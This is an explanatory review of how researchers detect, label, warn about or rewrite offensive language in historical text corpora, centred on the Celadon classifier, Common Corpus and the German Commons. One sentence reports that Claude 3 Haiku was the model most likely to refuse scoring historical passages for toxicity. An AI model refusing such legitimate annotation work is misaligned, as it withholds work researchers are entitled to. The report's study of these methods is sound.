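A language model trained on old books can still partly lose the old meanings of words when it is later trained on newer text. Hegde and colleagues trained a model on text from successive 50-year periods, then tested it again on the earliest period. Its perplexity had risen by 13% on sentences whose words had kept their connotations and by 34% on sentences with words whose connotations had changed. A method designed to prevent such forgetting helped much more with the stable words than with the changed ones.

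### A list of words that became insults

If developers knew which words had become insults, they could at least adjust a detector to account for them. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) set out to build a list of such words for English in *HALTT*. They merged nine existing lists of abusive words and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Words left |
|---|---|
| Nine lists merged | 21,263 |
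| Singular forms with a structured Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Both a neutral and an offensive sense, and enough uses in old newspapers and recent online posts | 2,503 |
| A small language model sees both senses in the definitions, with the word itself hidden | 522 |
| Two larger models judge that the word's status has changed | 23 |
| Check by hand | 19 |

Franzese and colleagues hid the word because models tend to treat whatever is offensive now as if it always had been. For the later stage, they used two versions of Google's Gemini 3. Each version labeled the words twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once in the role of a present-day one. If the two labels differed on whether a word was hateful, the researchers treated it as a possible change.

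The answers were very unstable. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their selected words, and runs of different models shared about 5%. Franzese and colleagues therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its selections and kept the 23 words that appeared in both models' pools. These included all five words they had chosen beforehand as a check, such as "snowflake" and "karen", which suggests the method can find famous examples. But because the runs agreed so little, repeating the whole exercise could easily produce a different list.

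All 19 words moved from neutral to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their old newspapers, whose editors seldom printed insults except in quotations. The list omits "spade" but includes "swine", which was an insult long before any of these newspapers existed. In Shakespeare's *Richard III*, Richmond calls the king a "foul swine". A detector that relied on the list could wrongly treat "swine" as harmless in an old book.

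### Terms in library and museum catalogues

Catalogue entries are easier to check than books because they are short and usually cleanly typed. *Don't Erase, Inform!* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the European project DE-BIAS that searches catalogue records for 687 contentious terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian, and shows readers an explanation of each one. Researchers, curators and more than 60 members and allies of the communities concerned helped write the vocabulary.

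About a quarter of the terms also have harmless meanings, such as "race" in the sense of a competition. The tool first reduces words to their dictionary forms, looks for matches and discards those that are part of a name. For an ambiguous term, a language model then classifies the use as derogatory or not, based on the surrounding text and the vocabulary's explanation.

| Version of the tool | Precision | Characters per second |
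|---|---|---|
| Word matching only | 0.70 | 15,112 |
| With name check | 0.71 | 15,092 |
| With name check and language model | 0.87 | 813 |

The language model cut the share of false alarms from 29% to 13%, the clearest evidence in these tests that models can tell one sense of a word from another. Bigger models did not help further. One with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.86, while two with 8 billion scored 0.88. Precision also varied by language, with the best models reaching 0.97 or 0.98 for French and Italian but only 0.76 for Dutch, which has many ambiguous terms.

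Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues could not measure recall. Contentious terms are so rare in catalogues that the researchers built their test set by searching for terms in their vocabulary, and the resulting set contains few examples of contentious language missing from that vocabulary. Participants also complained about what records left out, such as same-sex relationships, which a word search cannot find.

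The language model made the tool about nineteen times slower. At 813 characters a second, one graphics card would need nearly three years to process the 12 billion words of the Boston newspapers. A hundred cards would need about ten days, which a company that trains large models can afford. Checking the results by hand would be harder. DE-BIAS marked about 77,000 terms in 7.9 million catalogue records, and newspapers from 1900 would produce far more.

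### Better results on older text

*Prompting Across Time* (Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned models, which developers have post-trained to follow written requests, on two sets of text. One contained abusive language in Early Modern English, and the other was a modern hate-speech benchmark. The models classified the old text more accurately, even though its language was less familiar. This result seems to contradict the tests on the *Chanson de Roland* and the Gutenberg books.

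Hoeken and colleagues attribute this to the historical corpus's labels, which more clearly separated what counted from what did not and so gave the models a better-defined task.

The same five researchers had earlier drawn such a boundary for *The InviTE Corpus* (Spliethoff, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025), for which they labelled 1,975 sentences from books printed in England between 1485 and 1603. At first they sorted insults by gender, status, origin and religion, but a single insult often belonged in several categories. They settled on one main question, which was whether the sentence could disparage an opponent, either a person or a group. This question does not require annotators to decide, as many modern definitions of hate speech do, whether the writer was inciting violence or attacking people for a particular characteristic.

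Two annotators with historical training sometimes disagreed about whether a sentence contained invective. They both labelled 1,675 of the sentences and agreed on 87%. Most sentences contain no invective, so the two would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.53, which implies a chance agreement of about 72%. Kappa was lower, at 0.39, for whom or what an insult targeted.

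A high score therefore shows that a model can apply a particular definition, not that the definition is right for filtering a corpus. A developer can raise the score by choosing a definition that is easier to apply. By InviTE's definition, a bishop who calls Catholics idolaters while demanding their punishment and a prisoner who calls that bishop a tyrant have both written invective. A filter that removed all such writing would delete much of the public argument of the Reformation.

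The new result may be compatible with Demelas's. In Demelas's test, Detoxify scored sentences based on what it had learned from its training comments, and it missed contempt expressed without insults. Hoeken and colleagues told their models what to look for, and much of the target language was openly abusive. A model could quite plausibly recognise a Tudor insult and still miss a description of a forced baptism. Hoeken and colleagues also compared two datasets that differ in more than age, so their result does not show that old language is easier in general.

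Decision rules and worked examples in the instructions improved the results most, while longer definitions and historical background mattered less. Changes in wording still caused large swings in the results. Smaller models trained on labelled examples did better than the instruction-tuned ones, though the best instructions narrowed the gap. Spliethoff and colleagues had seen the same on the InviTE sentences, where models trained on both historical English and labelled examples did best. For a corpus that covers many periods and languages, someone would have to label new examples for each period and language.

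### When the judges disagree

*LLMs as Annotators* (Zhao, Siro and Hollink, 2026) compared models directly with groups of people. It used 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941, each with one of 88 potentially contentious words highlighted. Experts and paid online workers had judged whether the word was contentious in its context. In 836 excerpts (40%), at least one person disagreed with the rest.

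Their measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.58 among the experts and 0.51 among the online workers. With the best instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with the human judges was 0.53, and Llama 3's was 0.50. By this measure, the models agreed with the human judges about as well as the online workers agreed with each other.

They reached that result with a different pattern of mistakes. Their precision and recall, calculated from the rounded shares of right and wrong answers in Zhao and colleagues' report, depended heavily on the instructions. The human majority had labeled about a quarter of the excerpts contentious.

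| Model and instructions | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full guidelines in English, must give reasons | 30% | 63% | 76% |
| Llama 3, full guidelines in English, must give reasons | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Llama 3, full guidelines in Dutch, answer only | 57% | 40% | 96% |
| Llama 3, short question in Dutch, answer only | 17% | 71% | 50% |

Using Llama 3 to filter the excerpts could have removed 57% or 17% of them, depending on the wording of the prompt. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably be less erratic, but Hoeken and colleagues still found this sensitivity to wording in 2026.

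The models often flagged words regardless of what they referred to, such as "koppensneller" (headhunter) where it was the name of a knife and "primitief" where it described the condition of a plantation. Zhao and colleagues also report that the models flagged too little when a word had changed its meaning. Their examples include "marron", which can mean an escaped slave or the colour brown, and "homo", which in some excerpts meant a human being. Human judges flagged these uses more often than the models did. But if "marron" meant brown, the models were right not to flag it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the judges may not have known the older sense. A model that correctly left such uses unflagged would score worse when measured against these judgments.

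Other disagreements cannot be settled by historical research. Annotators had to judge whether a word was potentially offensive by current standards, so a respectful article from 1900 could count as contentious because of the name it used for a people. This rule is sensible for deciding which articles need a warning, but it would be a terrible way to decide what to delete.

When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly asked a model the same question, it nearly always gave the same answer, even for excerpts that had divided the human judges. Developers who see only the model's answers would not know which excerpts were controversial. DE-BIAS was more open about its disagreements. Its 145 volunteers cast over 10,000 votes on about 3,000 detected terms, and where the votes for and against differed by less than two, the organisers read the comments and decided. This produced a usable test set, but other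 organisers could have decided those cases differently.

### What bad scans add

Most of these tests avoided badly scanned text. Demelas used a clean translation, Hegde and colleagues used edited books, and Zhao and colleagues left out excerpts that their judges marked illegible. Detectors will probably do worse on a typical collection of scanned newspapers.

If OCR software misreads 20% of characters at random, a six-letter word has about a 26% chance of coming through intact (0.8⁶), so a word list would miss most slurs. If it misreads 3%, the chance is about 83%, and the list would miss about a sixth of them. A language model may recognise a damaged slur from the words around it, unless those are damaged too. Franzese and colleagues found the OCR errors in their newspapers so severe that standard language-processing software worked poorly, and they resorted to splitting the text into sentences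 at every full stop.

Inconsistent spelling has a similar effect even in a perfect transcription. The 16th-century pamphlets contain so many spellings of the same words that Hoeken and colleagues had to build a dictionary of variants before they could count anything.

Better technology reduces errors from scanning more directly than errors from the other three causes, because a developer can scan the page again with newer software. Rescanning costs money, though, and can introduce new errors. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that existing classifiers performed very poorly on the scans its developers had to work with, and describes Celadon, the classifier they built instead.

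## A classifier built for old text: Common Corpus

The French company Pleias built Celadon, a small toxicity classifier, for its training data, Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. According to the technical report *Common Corpus*, the collection holds almost 2 trillion tokens, about 44% of them from Open Culture, its section of old books and newspapers. Open Culture has about 550 billion words, roughly 45 times as many as the Boston newspapers.

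Arnett and colleagues first tried an existing classifier, which gave 0.99 out of 1 to a biblical passage on what the Israelites may eat and 0.97 to the inscription on a French church bell. They decided to build their own. They also didn't want to delete everything it flagged, so they planned to add warnings to some texts and have a language model rewrite others. The pipeline has six steps:

1. People score a handful of passages for five kinds of harm.
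2. The researchers adjust their instructions to Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, until its scores resemble the human ones.
3. Llama scores two million passages.
4. Celadon learns to predict Llama's scores from about 640,000 of these passages.
5. Celadon scores the corpus, and a rule sorts the texts into those to keep, those that need a warning and those to rewrite.
6. Llama writes the warnings and the new versions.

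### A handful of human scores

The five categories are race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Each passage gets a score from 0 to 3 in every category, so the highest possible total is 15.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, if at all |
| 1 | Implies a biased belief or hints at violence |
| 2 | Clearly expresses a biased belief, without much aggression or any effort to spread it |
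| 3 | Openly promotes hatred or one group's superiority, calls for violence, or presents stereotypes persuasively |

The annotators ignored slurs and looked for bias in what the writer was saying, which suits old newspapers better than searching for insults.

The human baseline is small, with 15 passages according to Arnett and colleagues, although their appendix prints 17. All of them come from American newspapers, so the baseline includes no German, Polish or Latin text. The appendix also contains careless mistakes. Three of the written explanations discuss the word "Chinaman" for passages that do not contain it, including one about a miners' stoppage and rent controls in Alaska. The report of the four drunken "Indians" in Washington State scores 0 for origin in the appendix but 2 in a later comparison with the models.

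Another passage describes the American South, where Black people did all the manual work and white people refused to do any. Its writer calls the whites lazy and says that no community can support so many idlers. The annotators gave the passage a 2 for race, even though they noted that the writer was describing the situation objectively and criticising it, which should mean a 0 on their own scale.

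### Two million scores from Llama

Arnett and colleagues tried three models on such passages. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to score too high and was the most likely to refuse. They chose the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 because they found its scores closest to the human ones and because anyone can download it to repeat the work. Adding worked examples to the instructions tended only to raise the scores, although it helped in Hoeken and colleagues' later tests on 16th-century invective.

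The detailed comparison covers just two passages. On the passage about Southern labour, Llama matched the human scores, including the doubtful 2 for race. On the report from Washington State, Llama gave 3 for race, 3 for origin and 2 for violence, while the human scores were 0, 2 and 0. The researchers later merged race and origin into one category.

Llama then scored passages from 13 collections in nine languages. The largest samples, of 250,000 passages each, came from American and French books and newspapers. The Italian sample had 200,000 passages, and the other eight samples, in German, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin, had 100,000 each. The researchers released the scored passages as ToxicCommons. Its download page, Pleias' *Toxic Commons* (2024), lists 1.96 million of them.

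Most passages scored 0 everywhere. Outside the violence category, generally fewer than 5% scored above 0, and no more than about 3% in any collection got the top score of 3. Violence scored highest because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event.

Llama also had to explain each score, and some explanations show that it misread the passage. One newspaper writer demanded that the state free women held in convents, and added that nobody should trust a priest in such a matter. Llama gave this a 3 for gender, explaining that the writer made assumptions about women who wanted to leave prison. It gave another article a 3 for religion partly because the writer called non-Mormons "Gentiles", which was Mormons' own word for them.

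Some of the passages that Arnett and colleagues give as examples from American newspapers can't have come from old newspapers. One describes a white supremacist who was "radicalized online" and recruits followers on social media. Another begins as a bloodthirsty oath attributed to the Jesuits, then switches to a chatbot's refusal and an offer to help with something else. A language model most likely invented this text while repairing damaged scans. Pleias had already run its own correction model, OCRonos, over the scanned collections, and *Common Corpus* acknowledges that OCRonos can end up rewriting the text on badly damaged pages.

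The two printed examples of extreme prejudice against disabled people also read like recent writing. Celadon had only 325 training passages with the top score in that category, so a few dozen invented ones would be enough to distort what it learned.

### What Celadon learned

Celadon has about 140 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. Arnett and colleagues built it by adding five outputs, one for each category, to an existing small language model, DeBERTa-v3-small. If trained on all two million passages, it could have done well by answering 0 every time, so they used no more harmless passages than passages with at least one score above 0.

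They also weighted the errors. In each category, the weight for a score i is

w_i = 4 × log(1 + E_i) / (sum of log(1 + E_k) over all four scores)

where E_i is the number of passages that should have got score i but didn't, plus the number that got it wrongly. The weights are meant to make Celadon concentrate on the scores it finds hard. In practice the logarithm flattens the differences. With the errors that Celadon made on race in the final test, the weights would be 1.07, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.92 for scores 0 to 3. A mistake about the most hateful passages would then cost Celadon slightly less than a mistake about harmless ones, because there are fewer of them to get wrong.

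The final test used about 133,000 passages that Celadon had not seen in training. Plain accuracy is misleading here because most passages score 0. For disability, Celadon was right 98.5% of the time, but a program that always answered 0 would have been right 98.0% of the time. Arnett and colleagues therefore also report a weighted accuracy. Their figures equal the average of Celadon's rates of agreement with Llama on the passages Llama scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. For disability, that is (99.3 + 57.4 + 57.6 + 64.5) / 4 = 69.7%, compared with 25% for the program that always answers 0.

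The second and last columns below come from the counts of right and wrong answers that Arnett and colleagues published.

| Category | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering 0 | Weighted accuracy | Share of 3s that Celadon scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 95.1% | 92.0% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Gender and sexuality | 95.5% | 93.3% | 71.4% | 57% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 89.9% | 72.9% | 61% |
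| Disability | 98.5% | 98.0% | 69.7% | 64% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 62.6% | 74.5% | 69% |

Arnett and colleagues write that when Celadon is wrong, its score is usually only one step too low. This is true of the most violent passages and those most hostile to a religion, but not of the most racist ones. Llama gave 2,565 test passages a 3 for race. Celadon gave 544 of them (21%) a 0, which was its most common mistake with these passages, more common than giving them a 2.

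All these figures measure agreement with Llama, so Celadon scores higher when it repeats Llama's mistakes. The test set also has a much higher proportion of harmful text than the corpus, because the researchers left out most of the harmless passages. In ordinary use, a larger share of the passages Celadon flags would be harmless.

### Keep, warn or rewrite

The rule adds up the five scores. A text with a total of 0 to 3 stays as it is, unless it scores 3 in one category. Those exceptions, and texts with a total of 4 to 6, count as mildly toxic and get a content warning. Texts with a total of 7 or more go to Llama for rewriting.

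The last column shows a stricter rule from the software company Weights & Biases, which uses Celadon to check the output of AI systems. The company's *Toxicity Scorer* flags any text that scores 2 or more in one category or 5 or more in total.

| Scores | Total | Arnett and colleagues | Weights & Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 2 | 2 | Keep | Flag |
| Race 1, gender 1, religion 1 | 3 | Keep | Pass |
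| Race 3 | 3 | Warn | Flag |
| Race 1, gender 1, religion 1, violence 1 | 4 | Warn | Pass |
| Race 3, violence 3 | 6 | Warn | Flag |
| Race 2, gender 2, religion 2, violence 1 | 7 | Rewrite | Flag |
| Race 3, religion 3, violence 1 | 7 | Rewrite | Flag |

A text that scores 3 for race and 0 elsewhere counts as mild, even though it openly promotes racial hatred by the researchers' own definition. It would still count as mild if it also called for murder, because each category contributes at most 3 and a text must score in at least three categories to reach 7. A pamphlet that urges readers to kill Black people but mentions no other kind of prejudice is therefore treated the same as a page with faint hints of four categories.

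The total therefore measures how many prejudices a text contains as much as how severe they are. This is a particular problem with newspapers, where one passage often contains several unrelated items. A sexist joke, a sneer at Catholics and a racist crime report could together trigger a rewrite that none of them would have triggered alone.

Arnett and colleagues deliberately set the thresholds high because Llama tended to be oversensitive, Celadon might add errors, and they considered overcorrection almost as harmful as undercorrection. Those are good reasons to let scattered low scores pass, but they don't explain why a single 3 has so little effect. A rule that sent every 3 to Llama for a second check would fit their definitions better.

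Weights & Biases tuned its stricter thresholds on Wikipedia comments and a set of modern test sentences, so they may not suit old books either. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, describes a different approach, used on web pages. The model's developers trained classifiers to treat any total above 0 as harmful, then removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted toxicity. This lets them decide in advance how much text to lose, but they remove the same share whether many of a language's pages are toxic or almost none are.

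### The cost of scoring everything

Speed was the main reason for building Celadon. On one Nvidia H100 AI chip, Llama took about 205 minutes to score 100,000 passages, while Celadon took 5.

If passages average 512 tokens, one H100 would need about 60 days to score Open Culture's 886 billion tokens with Celadon and nearly seven years with Llama. With a hundred chips, Llama would take less than a month. So a large company could do without Celadon, but the saving in computing time matters a great deal to one the size of Pleias, and neither would know how many of the scores are right.

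Under the rule, Llama rechecks texts that Celadon has flagged and is supposed to return them unchanged if it finds nothing harmful. This could catch some false alarms, but not the harmful texts that Celadon wrongly cleared, because Llama doesn't recheck those. It is also a weak check on the labels, because Llama produced them.

### The case for treating text instead of deleting it

Arnett and colleagues gave the scarcity of public-domain text as one reason for not deleting everything offensive. Pleias' *Detoxifying the Commons*, which announced Celadon's release, adds that deletion tends to remove text by and about minorities, as Dodge and colleagues found with C4.

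Scarcity is a good reason to put warnings on text instead of deleting it, but a much weaker reason to rewrite it. Pleias says it rewrote only about 1% of its data, and deleting that much would hardly shrink the corpus. A better reason to rewrite is that it might save the harmless parts of a long passage.

Arnett and colleagues also relied on Llama because they could not afford to pay people to check all the labels, and because reading hateful text all day harms people. These are good reasons not to have people check two million passages, but they don't explain why the human baseline had to be so small. Nine people who read the relevant languages could each check a hundred passages in a few days, which would show how often Llama mislabels text in Polish or Latin.

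### What a warning can do

The researchers had Llama generate warnings explaining why a text might be harmful, using legal, ethical, philosophical or cultural arguments. They translated the instructions so that a French text would get a French warning. If Llama flagged nothing harmful, they kept that result with the text as another training example for the model. For example, an Italian fable in which an old man throws stones at a youth to get him out of an apple tree got the warning "None".

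The warning appears before the text during training, so the model learns to predict both. This is meant to teach it to reason about harmful ideas as well as repeat them. Google used a related method for PaLM 2, marking part of the training text with codes based on toxicity scores from Perspective. But a model trained on a racist article with a warning in front still learns the article. If a user's question contains no warning, the model might well continue in the article's voice. Arnett and colleagues did not test whether it does.

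### What rewriting does to a source

Llama was instructed to hide the harmful content while staying as close as possible to the original style, tone and wording. The paper gives two examples of its rewriting, but neither text would qualify for rewriting by the human scores. The newspaper item about the army's only Black officer has a total of 3, which means a warning, and the passage on Southern labour has a total of 2, which means no treatment. Both are presumably there only to show what the instructions produce.

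In the item about the officer, Llama changed a sneer that the government was good at "disposing of" Black men into praise for its skill at addressing the concerns of African American leaders. Llama also removed the word that identified the politician John Langston as Black, so a reader can no longer tell why the writer was so sure that Congress would not seat him. And it changed the claim that his opponents "stole" votes to say that they "mishandled" them, although an accusation of fraud is not hate speech.

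Llama's rewrite of the passage on Southern labour is worse, because the original writer was attacking white idleness. Llama replaced "whites" with "wealthy landowners" and "blacks" with "laborers", which removes race and turns the passage into a quarrel between classes. The new version also contradicts itself, because the wealthy landowners still refuse to work when "poverty stares them in the face", a phrase Llama kept from the original.

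A model trained on enough text like this would understate both the racism in the 19th-century press and the number of people who objected to it. Rewriting is also harder to detect than deletion, because a rewritten passage looks like an original source, while a deleted one leaves a gap that a careful historian can at least suspect.

Rewriting would especially harm historical models. *Common Corpus* recommends the collection for building such models because most of its documents are dated. But an 1890 newspaper item that Llama rewrote in 2024 would presumably keep its original date, and a model trained on it would learn "African American leaders" as a phrase from 1890. The documented fields for each text include its title, date, licence and language, but none records a toxicity score or whether a model has changed the wording. In many cases a reader could use the identifier to find the library's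 original and compare the two, but few people who train a model on billions of documents will do that.

### What Pleias did to the published corpus

The published accounts don't agree on what happened to the corpus itself.

| Account | Treatment of harmful text |
|---|---|
| Arnett and colleagues | Warnings for mild cases, rewriting for the worst |
| Pleias, announcing Celadon | The same, with about 1% of the data rewritten |
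| AI Alliance | Removal or rewriting of the most harmful text |
| Stasenko and Langlais | Removal or rewriting |
| *Common Corpus* | Removal or rewriting in one description, "filter" in another |

The third account is *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training*, an announcement by AI Alliance, an industry group that supports the project. The fourth is *Announcing Common Corpus*, by Pleias's founders, Stasenko and Langlais. The last three accounts mention removal, which the original plan was designed to avoid. They don't mention warnings, so Pleias may have dropped them.

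Pleias very probably ran Celadon over the old texts and removed or rewrote some of them. None of the five accounts gives the number of documents Pleias deleted or the number that carry a warning, and the only figure for rewriting is the rough 1%. If that figure held for all of Open Culture, Llama would have written nearly 9 billion tokens of the published text, more than half the size of the Boston newspaper collection.

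### Whether any model became less toxic

The AI Alliance announced that the treated corpus has a greatly reduced potential for harm, but gave no measurements. Evaluations of models trained on the corpus don't measure this reduction either. Pleias' *Common Artifacts* (2024) lists Celadon among the tools used for the company's first models, which were trained only on Common Corpus. *Common Corpus* finds that two of the company's models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, perform about as well as other models of similar size.

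Those tests measured skill with language. One checks whether a model prefers a correct sentence to a nearly identical one with a grammatical mistake. In Middle French, the French of the late Middle Ages and the Renaissance, the smaller Pleias model was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The Pleias models evidently learned something from old books that Gemma had not learned from web pages. *Common Corpus* reports no test of whether the models produce less racist or violent text.

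A small model might produce little hateful text on such a test because Celadon worked, because most of Common Corpus is patents, laws, computer code and other dry material, or because hateful text was rare to begin with. To separate these causes, Pleias would have to train the same model twice, once on the original books and newspapers and once on the treated ones. When it released Celadon, Pleias said it hoped to provide evidence in future work that the procedure reduces harmful behaviour.

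## Checking 154 billion tokens: the German Commons

In October 2025, researchers from the University of Kassel, Leipzig University, the German National Library and other institutions released a large corpus of German text, most of it old. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) ran Celadon on a sample and concluded that the corpus contains very little harmful text. They ended the paper by saying that comprehensive moderation of the corpus is infeasible. The first claim rests on a misreading of Celadon's scale, and a few calculations show that the second is partly right.

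### What the corpus contains

The German Commons has 154.56 billion tokens in 35.8 million documents. Gienapp and colleagues wanted only text with a clear open licence, which ruled out most web pages. They gathered the text from 41 sources, many of them libraries, courts and parliaments.

| Subject | Tokens | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 72.7 billion | 47.0% | German and Austrian newspaper archives |
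| Culture | 54.5 billion | 35.3% | Public-domain books, speech transcripts |
| Web | 19.9 billion | 12.9% | YouTube subtitles, Wikipedia and its discussion pages |
| Politics | 3.6 billion | 2.3% | Debates of the Reichstag and the Bundestag |
| Law | 3.0 billion | 1.9% | Court decisions |
| Science | 0.8 billion | 0.5% | Open-access books and papers |
| Economics | 0.1 billion | 0.1% | Public procurement notices |

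News and culture make up 82% of the tokens. The largest newspaper source covers nearly 2,000 German titles from 1671 to 1994, including the Nazi years, when the regime controlled the press. Gienapp and colleagues don't say how much text comes from each period, and the published fields for each document don't include a date. Anyone wanting to exclude newspapers from 1933 to 1945 would have to trace each document's identifier back to the original collection.

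The researchers began with 304.6 billion tokens and kept about half. Their software removed text in other languages, badly scanned pages and repeated paragraphs, and it replaced email addresses and phone numbers with dummy ones. It also scored every document for perplexity and scan quality, but none of the steps checked for offensive content.

Some of the text may have been moderated before it reached the German Commons. The dataset started with the German part of Common Corpus and, under stricter rules on licences and quality, kept 70 billion of its 112 billion tokens. If Pleias had already used Celadon to remove or rewrite the worst German passages, a second check with Celadon would find fewer of them. The German Commons may also contain passages written by a language model. Its datasheet describes all the text as directly observable content from original sources, but the YouTube subtitles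 include automatic translations.

### What the datasheet says about offensive text

One of the datasheet's standard questions is whether the data might offend, insult or threaten someone who views it. Gienapp and colleagues answer "Potentially yes", because centuries of German writing may include views and language that people now find offensive. They add that "the scale and temporal range make comprehensive content moderation infeasible." They advise users to be cautious but don't name any use to avoid or any source that needs particular care.

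In the body of the paper, they conclude that the corpus contains "only minimal amounts of harmful or toxic content". Both statements could be true, since even a tiny share of 154 billion tokens is a lot of text, but the evidence for the second is weak.

### A scale that stops at 3

To check for toxicity, Gienapp and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 random paragraphs from each source, 385,467 in all, and scored them with Celadon. They describe the scores as running from 0 to 7 in each category and treat anything up to 3 as non-toxic. No paragraph scored above 3 in any category.

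Celadon can't give a score above 3 in any category, according to both Arnett and colleagues and *Common Corpus*. The higher numbers in Gienapp and colleagues' test match the thresholds of 4 and 7 in Arnett and colleagues' rule for sorting texts, but that rule applies them to the sum of all five category scores. Gienapp and colleagues seem to have applied them to each category separately, so no corpus could have failed their test, even one consisting entirely of Nazi propaganda.

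The scores themselves are still informative:

| Category | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 94% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Gender and sexuality | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Religion | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Disability | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Violence | 86% | 11% | 3% | 1% |

About 1% of the paragraphs got the top score for race and origin, which is meant for open racial hatred. Because that percentage is rounded, the number of paragraphs could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 5,800. Another 4% got a 2, for clearly expressing a biased belief. Gienapp and colleagues counted all of these paragraphs as non-toxic.

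They also report that on average 95% of paragraphs scored 0. This figure averages the five percentages in the first column of scores. The share of paragraphs that scored 0 in every category can't be higher than 86%, the figure for violence, and could be as low as 74% if no paragraph scored above 0 in more than one category. The Decoder's news report on the release, *German Commons shows that big AI datasets don't have to live in copyright limbo*, repeated the 95% figure and said the check had found very little toxic content.

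It would also be wrong to conclude that 1% of the corpus is racist propaganda. Celadon makes mistakes, the passages people scored to set up its training included no German, and Gienapp and colleagues don't report that anyone read the paragraphs it scored.

### Old newspapers in a sample full of court rulings

The sample differs greatly from the corpus because each source contributed up to 10,000 paragraphs, regardless of its size. Three newspaper archives and one collection of old books supply 79% of the corpus's tokens, but at most 40,000 of the sampled paragraphs, or about 10%. The eleven legal sources supply 2% of the tokens but could make up as much as 29% of the sample. Much of the sample is therefore modern text such as tax rulings, Wikipedia discussions and video subtitles. *Common Corpus* warns that Celadon may not work on web text without adaptation, because Pleias designed it for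 old and badly scanned writing.

Gienapp and colleagues report that the scores hardly differed between subjects, which would mean the lopsided sample matters little. But it would be surprising if patent rulings and 19th-century newspapers contained equal amounts of racial hatred, so Celadon's similar scores may reflect something else. Separate figures for each source would help to settle this, but they don't publish any.

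The German Commons paper also reports that a sentiment classifier rated 80.5% of the sampled text as neutral, including 92% of the news. It argues that mostly neutral text prevents a model from picking up systematic biases in sentiment. But a neutral tone does not protect a model from other kinds of bias, since a 1930s newspaper notice listing the professions closed to Jews could also be neutral in tone.

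### Reading everything and scoring everything

One person reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 2,900 years to read the corpus. This estimate assumes half a word per token, or about 77 billion words in total. Gienapp and colleagues counted tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks German words into more pieces than English ones because OpenAI designed the model mainly for English.

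Reading the text once would take 5.2 million hours and, at an assumed $20 an hour, cost about $103 million. That is far beyond the means of a university research group, but a very large company could pay it. Judging the text as well would take longer, and many decisions would be open to dispute if only one person read each passage.

Scoring the corpus by machine is much cheaper. The corpus contains about 309 million passages of 500 tokens each. At the speeds Arnett and colleagues measured on one Nvidia H100 chip, Celadon would take about 260 hours to score them all, and Llama about 10,600. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, scoring would cost under $800 with Celadon and about $32,000 with Llama.

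These estimates depend on the length of the samples Arnett and colleagues timed, which they don't report. The newspaper passages they print mostly have between 100 and 250 words, so passages of 250 German words might take up to twice as long. They also write that Celadon cuts off each text after 512 characters, but they probably mean 512 tokens. If they do mean characters, checking the whole corpus would require splitting it into about a billion shorter pieces, and Celadon would need roughly 860 hours to process them. Even that would be a trivial amount of computing compared with training a model.

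Gienapp and colleagues could therefore have scored every passage. At its published speed, Celadon would have taken about 20 minutes to score their sample and about 11 days to score the full corpus. They could then have published these scores alongside those for perplexity and scan quality, so that users could choose their own cut-off. A careless developer might delete everything above some score without checking it, but developers can already do that with their own classifiers.

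The German Commons is also small by current standards. Hartel and Dürr, of the German company Aleph Alpha, estimate that their models need at least 4 trillion tokens of German training text, counting repeats. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026) describes a model trained on about 27 trillion tokens, roughly 175 times the size of the German Commons. Scoring that much text with Celadon would take about 45,000 chip-hours, or $135,000 at the same rental price. A person would need roughly half a million working years to read it.

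### Why a score for every passage is not moderation

Suppose that 1% of the 309 million passages are toxic by some agreed definition, and that a detector finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, but not unreasonable for a small classifier.

The corpus would then contain about 3.1 million toxic passages. The detector would find 2.2 million of them and miss 0.9 million. It would also flag 6.1 million harmless passages, because 2% of a very large number is still a large number. Only 26% of the flags would be correct. In general, if p is the share of passages that are toxic, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless passages flagged by mistake,

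precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When harmful content is rare, precision depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. Halving f to 1% would raise the share of correct flags from 26% to 41%, while raising recall to 100% would increase that share only to 34%.

Deleting everything the detector flagged would shrink the corpus by 2.7% and reduce its toxic share from 1% to 0.3%. That may be worthwhile for someone who only wants less toxic text, but it would also remove about 3 billion tokens of harmless text, as much as all the laws and court decisions in the German Commons. Some kinds of writing would probably lose more harmless text than others, such as war reports and discussions of minorities, because detectors tend to make mistakes on them.

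A more careful developer could have people check every flagged passage. At one minute each, that would take 77 working years and cost about $2.8 million at $20 an hour. The checkers could keep the harmless passages from being removed, but they wouldn't find the 0.9 million harmful ones the detector missed. To find those, people would have to read the other 301 million passages, which would take nearly 2,800 working years.

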